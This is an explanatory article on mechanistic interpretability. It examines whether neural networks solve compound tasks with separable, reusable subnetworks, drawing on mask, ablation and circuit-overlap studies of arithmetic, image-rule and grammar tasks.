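# Do neural networks build complex tasks from reusable subnetworks?

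## Two questions about parts and sharing, and how they are tested

A neural network is a mathematical function that multiplies the signals passing through it by a very large number of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit the training examples. Nobody programs a method for the task into the network, and the trained weights are not labelled, so researchers have to work out afterwards what method training has produced. The field of mechanistic interpretability attempts this by tracing which weights and internal signals cause which outputs.

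Much of that work concerns how a network organises a task that has parts. A programmer would write one function for each part and reuse it in any other task that needed it, but nothing in training requires a network to be organised this way.

One question is whether a network that has learned a compound task contains a separate piece for each part of it. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks on sets of four pictures, each showing two shapes. In three of the pictures, one shape lies inside the other and touches it. The fourth breaks this rule, and the network has to pick it out. The rule has two subroutines, checking whether one shape is inside the other and checking whether the shapes touch. A network could compute these with two different sets of weights and then combine the results. It could also store a template of the whole arrangement, inside and touching,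 and compare every new picture with that. Lepori and colleagues call the solution with separate sets of weights structural compositionality.

The other question is whether a network uses the same machinery for different tasks. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", and the task is known as indirect object identification, or IOI. A different task is to read a passage that lists several objects with their colours, then give the colour of one. Both tasks require the model to find the right earlier word and copy it, and it might use the same machinery for both or separate machinery for each.

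The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. A network could show composition without reuse if it split the picture rule into an inside detector and a contact detector, then built a new inside detector from other weights when it learned a rule that combines inside with the number of shapes. Reuse without composition is also possible. A single mechanism that can't be divided into a finding step and a copying step might handle both the Mary task and the colours task.

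Widespread reuse makes neural networks easier to explain but harder to edit cleanly. If tasks share machinery, a laborious explanation of one task helps to explain the next; otherwise, researchers start again each time. But some editing methods correct a single fact by changing particular weight matrices, and Li and Subramani (2026) warn in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that such a change may disturb other behaviour if many tasks run through the same matrices.

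### Inside a transformer

Most of the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each of the model's layers then updates that list. The list at each token position, as it changes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream.

Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a head's basic job as retrieving information from the residual streams of earlier tokens. An MLP block processes one position at a time, using thousands of simple units called neurons. Heads and MLP blocks all add their output to the residual stream, and every later component takes the sum as its input, so a head in the second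 layer can directly influence an MLP block in the tenth. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

Heads and whole MLP blocks are the components of a transformer. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks across its 12 layers. The larger models that Li and Subramani examined have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. Whether a study analyzes components or neurons affects almost every result about sharing.

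### Masks, circuits, ablation and patching

A subnetwork is a subset of a trained network's weights or units, run with the rest switched off. A mask is a list of ones and zeros that specifies which to keep (one) and which to delete (zero). If θ stands for the trained weights and m for the mask, the subnetwork runs on θ ⊙ m, each weight multiplied by its own mask entry. To find a subnetwork, researchers freeze the weights and train the mask until the remaining weights perform one subroutine, with a penalty on the number of ones to keep the subnetwork small. Flipping every entry of the mask deletes that subnetwork and keeps the rest of the network.

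Training a mask is itself a kind of learning, so a search through millions of weights may assemble a working subnetwork that the original network never used as a unit. To check for this, Lepori and colleagues ran the same search on networks with random weights, and some of their results were statistically indistinguishable from that control.

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph, in which the nodes are components such as heads and neurons, and the edges are the routes by which one component influences another. A circuit is the part of the graph responsible for a behaviour. Their circuit for the Mary sentence has 26 attention heads, which together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. The heads that output the remaining name are called Name Mover Heads.

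Researchers test whether a part of a network matters by ablating it, which means switching it off to see what the network can no longer do. The crude version sets the part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the model may depend on the usual level of the signal. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Their reference sentences had the same grammar as the originals but used three unrelated names, none of them repeated. The average therefore keeps the information that a name appears in a certain position but loses the information that solves the task.

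Mean ablation also has critics. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses it but acknowledges that it can push a model into states that ordinary inputs would not produce, and can remove variation the model depends on. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that the choice of ablation method partly determines which circuit is judged best. This concern does not undermine every result, since Li and Subramani ran their experiments with zero ablation, repeated them with mean ablation, and reached the same conclusions.

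Patching, a finer tool, replaces one internal activation (the value of a signal at some point in the network) with its value on a different input. For example, the clean input can be the Mary sentence and the corrupted input a version with three unrelated names. On the clean sentence, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", by 3.56 on average over many such sentences. A researcher can run the clean sentence, insert one head's output from the corrupted run, and measure how far that gap shrinks. She can also insert a clean output into the corrupted run to see whether the preference for "Mary" returns. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the first test shows which activations the behaviour needs, and the second shows which are enough to restore it. Wang and colleagues also introduced path patching, which makes the replacement only along chosen routes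 and so separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

Patching components one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each, which takes a lot of computation in a large model. Recent studies therefore often estimate all the effects at once from gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. Li and Subramani extracted circuits with two such estimates. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than one method's circuits for two different tasks, so the circuit found depends partly on the method used.

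### Why correct answers settle neither question

Judging this from outside, by checking which questions a network gets right, would be much easier. Most earlier work on composition did roughly that, testing whether networks could handle new combinations of familiar elements. Lepori and colleagues explain why the results are weak evidence about internal structure. A probabilistic model designed with separate representations of shape and colour may still report a red circle when shown a blue one, if it starts with a strong expectation that things are red.

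Real language models sometimes answer two-step problems correctly without apparent use of the intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave models problems such as going from a film to its director and then to the director's year of birth (*Cape Fear* to Martin Scorsese to 1942). They used the logit lens, which translates the residual stream at each layer into vocabulary, to check whether the intermediate answer appears. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it did for some tasks. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish word. For films, no director appeared before the year, even when the model answered correctly. Across tasks, the strength of the intermediate signal accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy.

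The logit lens picks up only some of what the residual stream contains, so a missing signal is weaker evidence than a visible one, though an intervention by Khandelwal and Pavlick gave results consistent with it. Finding an intermediate answer also doesn't show that a separate subnetwork computes it, because overlapping weights could compute both steps. But the result does show that equally correct answers can come from different internal routes. Even when the same model had solved both steps on their own, it failed the combined problem in 20 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the task.

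A model's behaviour also can't show whether it reuses a subnetwork across tasks. Suppose a model does equally well on the Mary sentence and the colour task, and makes errors on the same kinds of phrasing in both. One shared circuit would produce that pattern, but so would two separate circuits that training had shaped on similar text.

### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

The tests that can decide are interventions. A part of a network is sufficient for a task if it performs the task alone, with everything else ablated. It is necessary if the network fails once the part is gone. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives both a number. Let m be a measure of success such as the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John". Then

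faithfulness = (m of the circuit alone − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

and completeness is the same fraction with the circuit ablated and the rest left running. An ideal circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Suppose the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model 1, the circuit alone 4.6, and the model without the circuit 1.8. Faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. Completeness is 0.8/4, or 0.2, so the rest of the network still manages a fifth of the job.

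A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail the other. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits for 16 short prompts in the style of children's stories. With a budget of 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but removing the circuit cut the probability of the expected word to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but removing it left much of the probability in place, a sign of redundant pathways. Wang and colleagues found another form of redundancy in 2022. Some heads in GPT-2 small normally do not copy the name to the output, but start doing so when an experimenter knocks out the Name Mover Heads.

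So when removing a part does little harm, the part may be irrelevant, or something else may have taken over. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) distinguishes necessity from a stricter standard, also called completeness, which goes back to Wang and colleagues. Under this standard, the circuit must include everything that would affect the behaviour under some ablation of the network. A backup head therefore counts as part of the circuit, although it contributes almost nothing while the network is intact.

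Ablation can also overstate how necessary a circuit is, because removing any part of a network tends to hurt performance. To control for this, Li and Subramani ablate a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and count only the extra damage from removing the circuit. If a model scores 90 percent intact, 80 percent after the random ablation and 35 percent without its circuit, the necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) applies a similar check to attention heads that matter when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Ablating random sets of five heads from the same upper layers changed its behavioural measure by between −0.03 and +0.02 on average, compared with −0.31 to −0.83 for the heads it had identified as favouring the prompt.

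A circuit that beats its random control may still be one that the network needs for everything. Specificity is the degree to which ablating a task's circuit harms that task more than others. Li and Subramani measure it by subtracting the average accuracy a task loses when they ablate other tasks' circuits from the accuracy it loses when they ablate its own. If addition loses 60 points without the addition circuit and 55 points without the circuits for unrelated tasks, the specificity gap is 5 points, and "addition circuit" is a misleading name. They found gaps of about 5 points or less for circuits made of whole components.

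To test composition, researchers check the subnetwork for "inside" both alone and removed. Alone, it should answer questions about inside and fail on contact. With it removed, the network should fail on inside and still answer questions about contact. Testing reuse also requires an unrelated task. If removing the Mary circuit also ruins the colour task, the two tasks may share a method, or the circuit may contain something that all text processing needs. In the second case, removing it should ruin the unrelated task too. Researchers can also measure cross-task faithfulness by running one task's circuit by itself on the other task.

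Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of small formal proofs that used either one logical rule or several combined. They ablated the components that appeared in the circuit for a combined proof but not in the circuits for its single rules. Accuracy fell on the combined proofs but mostly held up on the single rules. The tasks were synthetic, and the ablated model had been trained with most of its weights held at zero, which makes circuits easier to separate than in an ordinary language model.

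### Counting what two circuits share

The commonest evidence for reuse is simpler than any of this: find a circuit for each task and count the common units. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common.

Some overlap arises by chance. If two "circuits" of 20 units are picked at random from a network of 100, each unit in one has a 20 percent chance of also being in the other, so they share 4 on average. With 4 shared units, the circuits together cover 20 + 20 − 4 = 36 units, and the index is 4/36, or about 0.11. The number of shared units follows the hypergeometric distribution. It is 8 or more in about 2 percent of draws, and 10 or more in fewer than one draw in a thousand.

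Chance overlap grows quickly with the size of the circuits relative to the network:

| Units in the network | Units in each circuit | Shared by chance | Share of each circuit | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.4 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.11 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 80 | 64 | 80% | 0.67 |

A report that two tasks "share half their circuit" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the circuits are. If each circuit has 20 of 100 units, sharing half is strong evidence that the overlap is not due to chance. If each has 50 of 100, sharing half is the overlap expected by chance, yet the Jaccard index is 0.33 in both cases. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of 10 attention heads in models with far more heads. Random sets of that size would have an expected index below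 0.01, and the probability of sharing 5 of 10 heads by chance was under one in a million. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) sets the chance overlap at about one head by taking the K most important heads for each task, with K close to the square root of the total number of heads.

However, uniform random picking is the most lenient baseline, because no extraction method picks units uniformly. Suppose 10 of the 100 units are MLP blocks and the method includes all 10 in every task's 20-unit circuit. Two circuits then share those 10 plus about one more by chance, which raises the index from 0.11 to about 0.38 even if the tasks are unrelated. A fairer control preserves the method's selection biases, for instance by shuffling heads only within their layer or by matching the mix of heads and MLP blocks.

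The count also depends on which parts of the circuits are compared and how ties are broken. Sheng and Fu compared circuits from an ordinary transformer and from a version with 75 percent of its weights held at zero. Overlap was high for the ten top-scoring attention heads but low, in places close to the random baseline, for groups of connections between components. Many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule for choosing among them favoured the same heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap between heads fell sharply.

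## Addition and multiplication in one network: separate weights, little sharing

Lepori and colleagues based their picture-rule test on an older study, *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), in which Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber trained masks on ordinary networks that had learned arithmetic, command translation and school mathematics. They named two properties that a network built from parts should have: specialisation, which means using different weights for very different functions, and reuse, which means using the same weights whenever it performs the same function. They treated both as matters of degree, and concluded that common networks tend to specialise but fail to reuse weights.

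Reuse here means that a single network that has to add twice contains one adder instead of two. This is narrower than sharing between the Mary task and the colour task.

### How the masks count sharing

Csordás and colleagues masked individual weights because they regard units as doing little more than carrying signals. Two functions can use the same unit but compute with entirely different weights. They trained each mask on examples of one function only. The entries had to be exactly zero or one, since a fractional mask could rescale the weights and create a function the network never had. A weak penalty on mask size leaves in unneeded weights, which overstates sharing. To set the penalty, they trained a mask on the full task, raised the penalty until accuracy began to fall, and then lowered it slightly.

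They compared masks with two counts. One is the Jaccard index, which they call intersection over union. The other divides the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask:

IoMin(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

The Jaccard index and IoMin can differ a great deal. In the arithmetic experiment, the multiplication mask contained 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask. Even if every addition weight had also been in the multiplication mask, the Jaccard index would have been only 1/3.8, or about 0.26, while IoMin would have been 1.

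Nobody knows how much weight sharing to expect between two functions, so Csordás and colleagues relied mainly on accuracy, measured first with only each function's weights active and then with only the remaining weights active (the inverted mask).

### Two operations in one network

One test of specialisation used networks trained to add and multiply two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result, so that 75 + 85 gives 60. Both operations use the same input units for the numbers and the same output units for the answer, and two further input units indicate which operation to perform. One version was a feedforward network, which passes the signal once through five layers of 2,000 units. The other was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps and carries a memory from each step to the next. Both learned the task almost perfectly.

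The weights for each operation were enough to perform it on their own. With only the addition weights running, the feedforward network got 100 percent of the additions right and none of the multiplications. With only the multiplication weights, it got 100 percent of the multiplications right and 1 percent of the additions, which is about chance, and it tended to multiply the numbers it was supposed to add. The LSTM tended instead to give an answer that was neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined. In both networks, the two sets of weights overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers.

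Removing the weights gave much weaker evidence of separation. Without the addition weights, the feedforward network still got 69 percent of multiplications right, but without the multiplication weights it failed at both operations. The LSTM failed at both whichever set Csordás and colleagues removed. They attributed this to the shared weights, especially in the input and output layers, and noted that inverting a mask is informative only when two functions use entirely separate weights. The specialisation they found is therefore partial, and they conceded that it may be too weak to stop training on one operation from damaging the other.

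### The same operation twice

The reuse experiment should have made sharing easy, because both tasks are the same operation on numbers from the same range. The network receives four numbers, a, b, c and d, and has to output a + b and c + d, again keeping two digits, but each sum has its own input and output units. A feedforward layer can't use the same weights for two sums at once, so Csordás and colleagues ran the feedforward network twice, setting a different pair of numbers to zero each time. One LSTM processed both pairs together, and another processed them one after the other.

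All the networks shared few weights between the sums. Removing the weights for one sum destroyed most of that sum's accuracy and barely touched the other:

| Task | Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that function | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add and multiply | Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Add and multiply | Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| Add and multiply | LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
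| Add and multiply | LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Add twice | Feedforward | a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Add twice | Feedforward | c + d | 21% | 92% |
| Add twice | LSTM, both pairs together | a + b | 2% | 100% |
| Add twice | LSTM, both pairs together | c + d | 2% | 99% |

By this test, two copies of addition were more separate than addition and multiplication were. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on whether two functions use the same inputs and outputs than on whether they perform the same operation.

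The masks could also show little sharing if the search were bad at finding shared weights. To check, the researchers copied the input and output weights of one sum over those of the other in a trained feedforward network. The hidden layers then received identical signals for both sums, and the masks showed almost perfect sharing in those layers. The method can therefore detect a shared adder when the network has one.

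In another check, Csordás and colleagues removed one sum's weights from the hidden layers only, and the network still got about 90 percent right on both sums. The hidden layers apparently hold several subnetworks that can each add, though the researchers could not explain why. This redundancy could lower the overlap between masks, since two searches might find different adders. It probably doesn't explain the main result, because the masks did converge on the same weights in the network with copied connections.

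Csordás and colleagues found similarly little sharing when a network learned tasks one after another. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been scrambled in a different fixed way. A new first layer could undo the scrambling, which would let the network reuse its later layers unchanged. The researchers reset the first layer for every task so that it always had free weights. Even so, the tasks shared under 20 percent of their weights in the later layers, where full sharing was possible, until the network ran out of free weights. Sharing there rose considerably when the researchers started each new mask with a strong preference for old weights, so the training procedure could find a shared solution when biased toward one.

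They attribute the difficulty to routing. To use one adder for both sums, a network has to deliver c and d to it in the same internal format as a and b, then send the answer to a different place. An ordinary network can move signals only by multiplying them by weights, which usually changes their format too. Learning a second adder may be easier. The control experiment fits this account, since copying the connections by hand solved the delivery problem and sharing followed.

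Csordás and colleagues doubt that a transformer's attention solves this lack of sharing. For a × b + c × d, a transformer could apply one multiplier in parallel at two positions in the same layer. For a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

### Commands and school mathematics

The remaining experiments look for problems caused by missing reuse. SCAN is a set of artificial commands, such as "jump twice", that a network translates into action sequences, such as JUMP JUMP. One split includes "jump" in the training set only on its own and saves every command that combines it with something else for the test. Another trains on short sequences and tests on longer ones. Networks usually fail these tests, for one of two reasons. A network may have learned a general procedure for "twice" without learning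 that it applies to "jump", or it may have learned only patterns for particular combinations.

To separate these explanations, Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all the commands, so that the weights could handle every kind. They then froze the weights, trained a mask on the training part of each division, and ran the remaining weights on the test part. They reasoned that if the network used general rules, the training part would use all of them, and the mask would keep every weight the test part needed. Instead, accuracy dropped sharply on the test part. In the LSTM, the mask trained without "jump" combinations removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the JUMP action.

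Csordás and colleagues found a similar result on the Mathematics Dataset, which contains school problems written as text and sorted into easy, medium and hard. They trained a separate transformer on all three levels of each of five tasks, including solving linear equations, differentiating and sorting numbers. In every task, masks trained on the easy problems lost accuracy on the hard ones, although the same rules govern both. The size of the loss is difficult to interpret because the hard sets include some easier problems, so a network can score above zero without solving any hard ones.

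They took both results as evidence that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations. The experiments don't support a conclusion that strong. A network could have one general mechanism for "twice" and still need a few extra weights to connect "jump" to it. A mask trained on examples that never connect the two would delete those extra weights, because the penalty favors deleting any weight the training examples don't need. The network would then fail on "jump twice" even though the general mechanism was intact. The experiments show that some weights serve only some of the cases under a rule, but other weights could still serve all of them.

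### Were they looking for the right thing?

Lepori and colleagues object that Csordás and colleagues trained masks for portions of SCAN, not for individual operations within it. The network could have contained a general "repeat" operation, which turns "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP, without the masks revealing it. A direct test would be to train a mask on repetition with several other verbs, then check whether the weights it keeps can also repeat "jump". Neither team ran this test. When Lepori and colleagues trained masks for named subroutines in picture and grammar tasks, they often found separable subnetworks.

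The objection is a good one against the SCAN and Mathematics Dataset results. It does not apply to the double-addition result, where each mask targeted an operation and the network performed that operation with two sets of weights. Separable subnetworks for "inside" and "contact" do not show reuse either. Lepori and colleagues leave open how such internal structure relates to success on new combinations, which later experiments with formulas address.

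Both teams' methods have another limitation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that masks with values between zero and one favour pieces of a network that line up with individual weights or neurons, but training may not build pieces that way. If two functions used the same weights in different combinations, a mask could keep or drop each weight but could not separate the combinations.

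### Later tests of reuse

Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, studied networks trained on logical functions whose structure they had designed. In one, all 16 outputs depend on the same intermediate result, which a network can compute with three units in one layer and two in the next. Networks trained in the standard way spread this computation over nearly all their units, however wide the layers were. After Patil and colleagues repeatedly removed units and retrained, then did the same with connections, the networks had a small set of units that the outputs reuse.

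This is an easier kind of reuse than the double-addition task requires. The network computes a result once and sends it to several places, whereas an adder used twice has to accept different inputs. Patil and colleagues draw this distinction and cite Csordás and colleagues for the view that a network must relearn an operation for each new set of inputs.

In their position paper *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* (2026), Chindemi and Grewe argue that standard training does nothing to tie a function to one identifiable set of weights that stays the same across contexts. On this point the paper relies on earlier failures, including those on SCAN, so it adds no independent test.

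Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) came closest to a retest in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*. They trained small feedforward networks to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same pair of seven-bit numbers, with separate output units for each operation. A penalty on the size of the weights encouraged the networks to use few connections. To find the weights for an operation, they deleted each weight in turn and measured how much that operation's output changed. They then selected the quarter of each layer's weights with the largest effect, leaving out any whose effect was negligible.

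The weights for one operation preserved much of its accuracy but did worse on the others. Specialisation was strongest in the last hidden layer, while earlier layers stayed more general. It also depended heavily on the penalty. On a score that approaches 1 when each weight matters to only one operation, the median for the last hidden layer was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one. This pattern fits the finding that where tasks share weights depends on which inputs and outputs they have in common, because these operations share inputs but have separate outputs.

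Shi and colleagues then rebuilt a(a + b) from the pieces without any retraining. They ran the addition weights on a and b, rounded the output to zeros and ones, and fed it with a into the multiplication weights. In another arrangement, they computed a² and ab separately and passed the results to the addition weights. At the two strongest penalties shown, both arrangements matched or beat the full network's accuracy on a(a + b). The score counts individual bits, so guessing would get roughly half of them right, but matching the full network is still a demanding standard.

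The addition weights therefore work on inputs that come from another part of the computation, as reuse requires. But Shi and colleagues made the connections themselves and converted each intermediate result into the format of an ordinary input, so their experiment does not establish that the trained network uses its own adder when it computes a(a + b). The experiment supports Csordás and colleagues' 2020 explanation that a network can learn a reusable operation and still lack the routing to use it twice.

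## Image rules and grammar rules: a mask for each part

Training gave the arithmetic networks a separate correct answer for each operation, which somewhat encouraged them to use separate weights for each. In a compound task such as the picture rule, a network gets only one correct answer per example and never has to identify which half of the rule the odd picture broke. Lepori and colleagues tested whether networks still develop separate subnetworks for the two halves.

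They write a compound rule as C = SR₁ & SR₂, where each SR is a subroutine with a yes-or-no answer. They call a network structurally compositional to the extent that each subroutine has its own subnetwork, which computes only that subroutine and can be deleted without much harm to the other. A network without this structure has learned only the conjunction, and no subset of its weights computes either subroutine alone.

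### From four pictures to a choice

In the picture task, which Lepori and colleagues call Inside-Contact, the odd picture breaks the rule because one shape is inside the other without touching it, touches it from outside, or does neither. An image-recognition network followed by a small MLP turns each picture into a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding. The model then takes the dot product of every pair of embeddings, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, and chooses the picture least similar to the others. Random guessing is correct 25 percent of the time.

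A toy example shows why the two kinds of solution behave differently under damage. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, one from an inside detector and one from a contact detector, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The three rule-following pictures get (1, 1), and the odd one, with one shape inside the other but not touching it, gets (1, 0). Two rule-following pictures have a similarity of 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, while a rule-following picture and the odd one have a similarity of 1. Each rule-following picture's similarities to the other three add up to 5, and the odd one's add up to 3, so the model correctly picks the odd one.

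If a researcher disables the inside detector, the first number in every embedding becomes 0. The odd picture becomes (0, 0), the others become (0, 1), and the model still picks correctly. But if the odd picture had broken the inside rule, all four embeddings would be (0, 1) and the model could only guess. Disabling the detector therefore removes the model's ability to check one half of the rule but not the other.

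A model that used a template would compute one number, 1 for a picture that matches the whole arrangement and 0 for any other. It would solve the full task just as well, but damaging the template would hurt its performance equally whichever half of the rule the odd picture broke.

The toy model with two detectors never computes "inside and touching". It keeps the detectors' answers separate in the embedding, and the odd picture is found by comparing the pictures' embeddings. The odd-one-out task therefore tests whether a network has separate detectors, but not whether it can pass the result of one operation to another, as a(a + b) requires.

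### Learning a mask for one half of the rule

Lepori and colleagues first trained a network on the full rule, aiming for near-perfect accuracy. They left out dropout, which switches off random units during training, because it makes networks more resistant to having parts removed. Then they froze the weights.

To find the inside subnetwork, they made a new set of examples in which the three matching pictures have one shape inside the other and the odd picture does not. Whether the shapes touch varies freely, so detecting contact doesn't help identify the odd picture. They made a corresponding set to find the contact subnetwork.

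Choosing the best mask by trial would mean comparing every possible combination of zeros and ones over millions of weights. They used a method called continuous sparsification, which *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* (2019), by Savarese, Silva and Maire, introduced as a way of making networks smaller. The original method trains the weights and the mask together. Lepori and colleagues kept the weights fixed, since they wanted to learn about a network that already existed. The method gives each weight an adjustable number s and minimises

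L(θ ⊙ σ(βs)) + λ Σ σ(βs)

Here L is the error on the inside examples, θ the frozen weights, and σ the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The second term is the penalty that keeps the subnetwork small.

The temperature β rises to 200 during training. With β at 1, an s of 0.05 gives a mask entry of 0.51 and an s of −0.05 gives 0.49, so both weights have about half strength and the search can still adjust the mask smoothly. With β at 200, the same values of s give 0.99995 and 0.00005. At the end of training, every weight with a positive s stays and the others become zero.

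They set λ to 10⁻⁸. ResNet50, one of their image networks, has about 28 million weights to mask, so keeping all of them would add 0.28 to the loss. Guessing among four pictures gives a loss of about 1.39. Finding a subnetwork that works can therefore lower the loss much more than finding a small one.

They tested each subnetwork on two sets of examples. In both sets, the three matching pictures are always inside and touching, as they were when the network learned the rule. The odd picture breaks the half of the rule that the mask was trained on in the target set, and the other half in the other set. Suppose the inside subnetwork gets 95 percent on the inside set and 30 percent on the contact set. A compositional network should give a large positive gap like this one, which is +65 points. They then removed the subnetwork by inverting the mask. A compositional network might now get 35 percent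 on the inside set and 90 percent on the contact set, a gap of −55 points. A network that uses a template should give a gap near zero in both tests. They counted accuracies below 25 percent as 25 percent, so that differences between scores worse than guessing could not create a trend.

### Three image rules and two kinds of agreement

The image experiments used three rules, each combining two of the subroutines inside, contact and number. For number, the matching pictures all contain the same number of shapes and the odd one contains a different number. The target number changes between examples, so a network cannot tell from a single picture whether it fits, as it can for inside and contact.

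Lepori and colleagues trained ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, which has more units per layer, three times on each rule from different random starting weights. They also tried a vision transformer, an image model built from attention heads and MLP blocks, but dropped it because it never reached 90 percent on any rule. It reached 86 percent on Number-Contact and at most 54 percent on the other two. One of the three ResNet50 networks trained on Inside-Contact reached only 76 percent, leaving two that had learned the rule.

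The language experiments used BERT-Small, a four-layer transformer, and sentences instead of pictures. In subject-verb agreement, "the house near the fields is on fire" is grammatical, but changing "is" to "are" makes it ungrammatical. The two subroutines determine whether the subject is singular and whether the verb is singular. Reflexive anaphora concerns words such as "herself" and "themselves", and its subroutines determine whether the pronoun is singular or plural and whether its antecedent, the noun it refers to, is singular or plural. Lepori and colleagues built separate tasks for singular and plural sentences. If sentences with a plural subject and a plural verb had counted as breaking the rule, a model with any knowledge of English would have had to treat some grammatical sentences as wrong.

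The subject is always the second word of the sentence, so a network could find whether the subject is singular or plural without any concept of a subject. Lepori and colleagues say this does not matter for their purpose, because they were studying how the subroutines are arranged in the weights, not how the network carries out each one.

### What happened when they removed the subnetworks

For each combination of rule, subroutine and network type, Lepori and colleagues trained three masks per network. They then tested, with and without the subnetwork, whether the gap in accuracy differed from zero. The table gives the size of each test statistic. In the last two columns, values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 percent level. The last column compares the removal results with those from untrained networks, a control Lepori and colleagues ran only for ResNet50 and BERT-Small.

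| Rule | Subroutine | Network | Subnetwork alone (z) | Subnetwork removed (χ²) | Removal, trained against untrained (χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside-Contact | Inside | ResNet50 | 50.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Inside-Contact | Contact | ResNet50 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Inside-Contact | Inside | Wide ResNet50 | 6.7 | 0.9 | – |
| Inside-Contact | Contact | Wide ResNet50 | 72.4 | 4.5 | – |
| Inside-Number | Inside | ResNet50 | 11.1 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
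| Inside-Number | Number | ResNet50 | 18.4 | 21.7 | 49.0 |
| Inside-Number | Inside | Wide ResNet50 | 14.9 | 3.0 | – |
| Inside-Number | Number | Wide ResNet50 | 5.2 | 2.5 | – |
| Number-Contact | Contact | ResNet50 | 6.5 | 40.3 | 57.5 |
| Number-Contact | Number | ResNet50 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Number-Contact | Contact | Wide ResNet50 | 6.2 | 297.0 | – |
| Number-Contact | Number | Wide ResNet50 | 9.4 | 1.3 | – |
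| Subject-verb | Subject | BERT-Small | 4.5 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Subject-verb | Verb | BERT-Small | 3.7 | 1.7 | 70.1 |
| Anaphora | Pronoun | BERT-Small | 6.1 | 5.6 | 122.6 |
| Anaphora | Antecedent | BERT-Small | 2.6 | 17.8 | 17.9 |

When run alone, the subnetworks did better on their own subroutine than on the other in all 16 cases. Removing them produced a significant gap in 8 of the 16: three of six for ResNet50, two of six for Wide ResNet50 and three of four for BERT-Small. Chance would produce about one such result in 16 tests, so the removal effect is real in at least some networks. The other 8 cases lack clear evidence that one subroutine survives the loss of the other, which the definition requires.

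Inside-Contact, which Lepori and colleagues use to explain the idea, has the weakest evidence of the three image rules. Only one of its four removal tests is significant, and only narrowly.

The exact sizes of the statistics are not very reliable. Each image test has at most three independent observations, one per trained network, because masks trained on the same network are not independent of each other. Lepori and colleagues allowed for this by grouping the results by network, but that correction tends to understate uncertainty when there are very few groups. A z value of 50 or 72 from three networks probably reflects this problem. Small samples also make it easy to miss a real effect, so a failed removal test does not show that the subroutines are entangled.

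### Number and contact

Number-Contact is the clearest mixed case. Removing the contact subnetwork produced the predicted gap in both ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, but removing the number subnetwork produced no significant gap in either. Lepori and colleagues concluded that ResNet50 computes contact in a small, modular subnetwork and number more diffusely across the network.

The paper's own counts of the weights in each subnetwork don't fit the word "small". In two of the three ResNet50 networks, the contact mask kept between 31 and 42 percent of the weights it covered, while the number mask kept 1 to 2.5 percent. In the third, the contact mask kept about 4 percent and the number mask about 9 percent.

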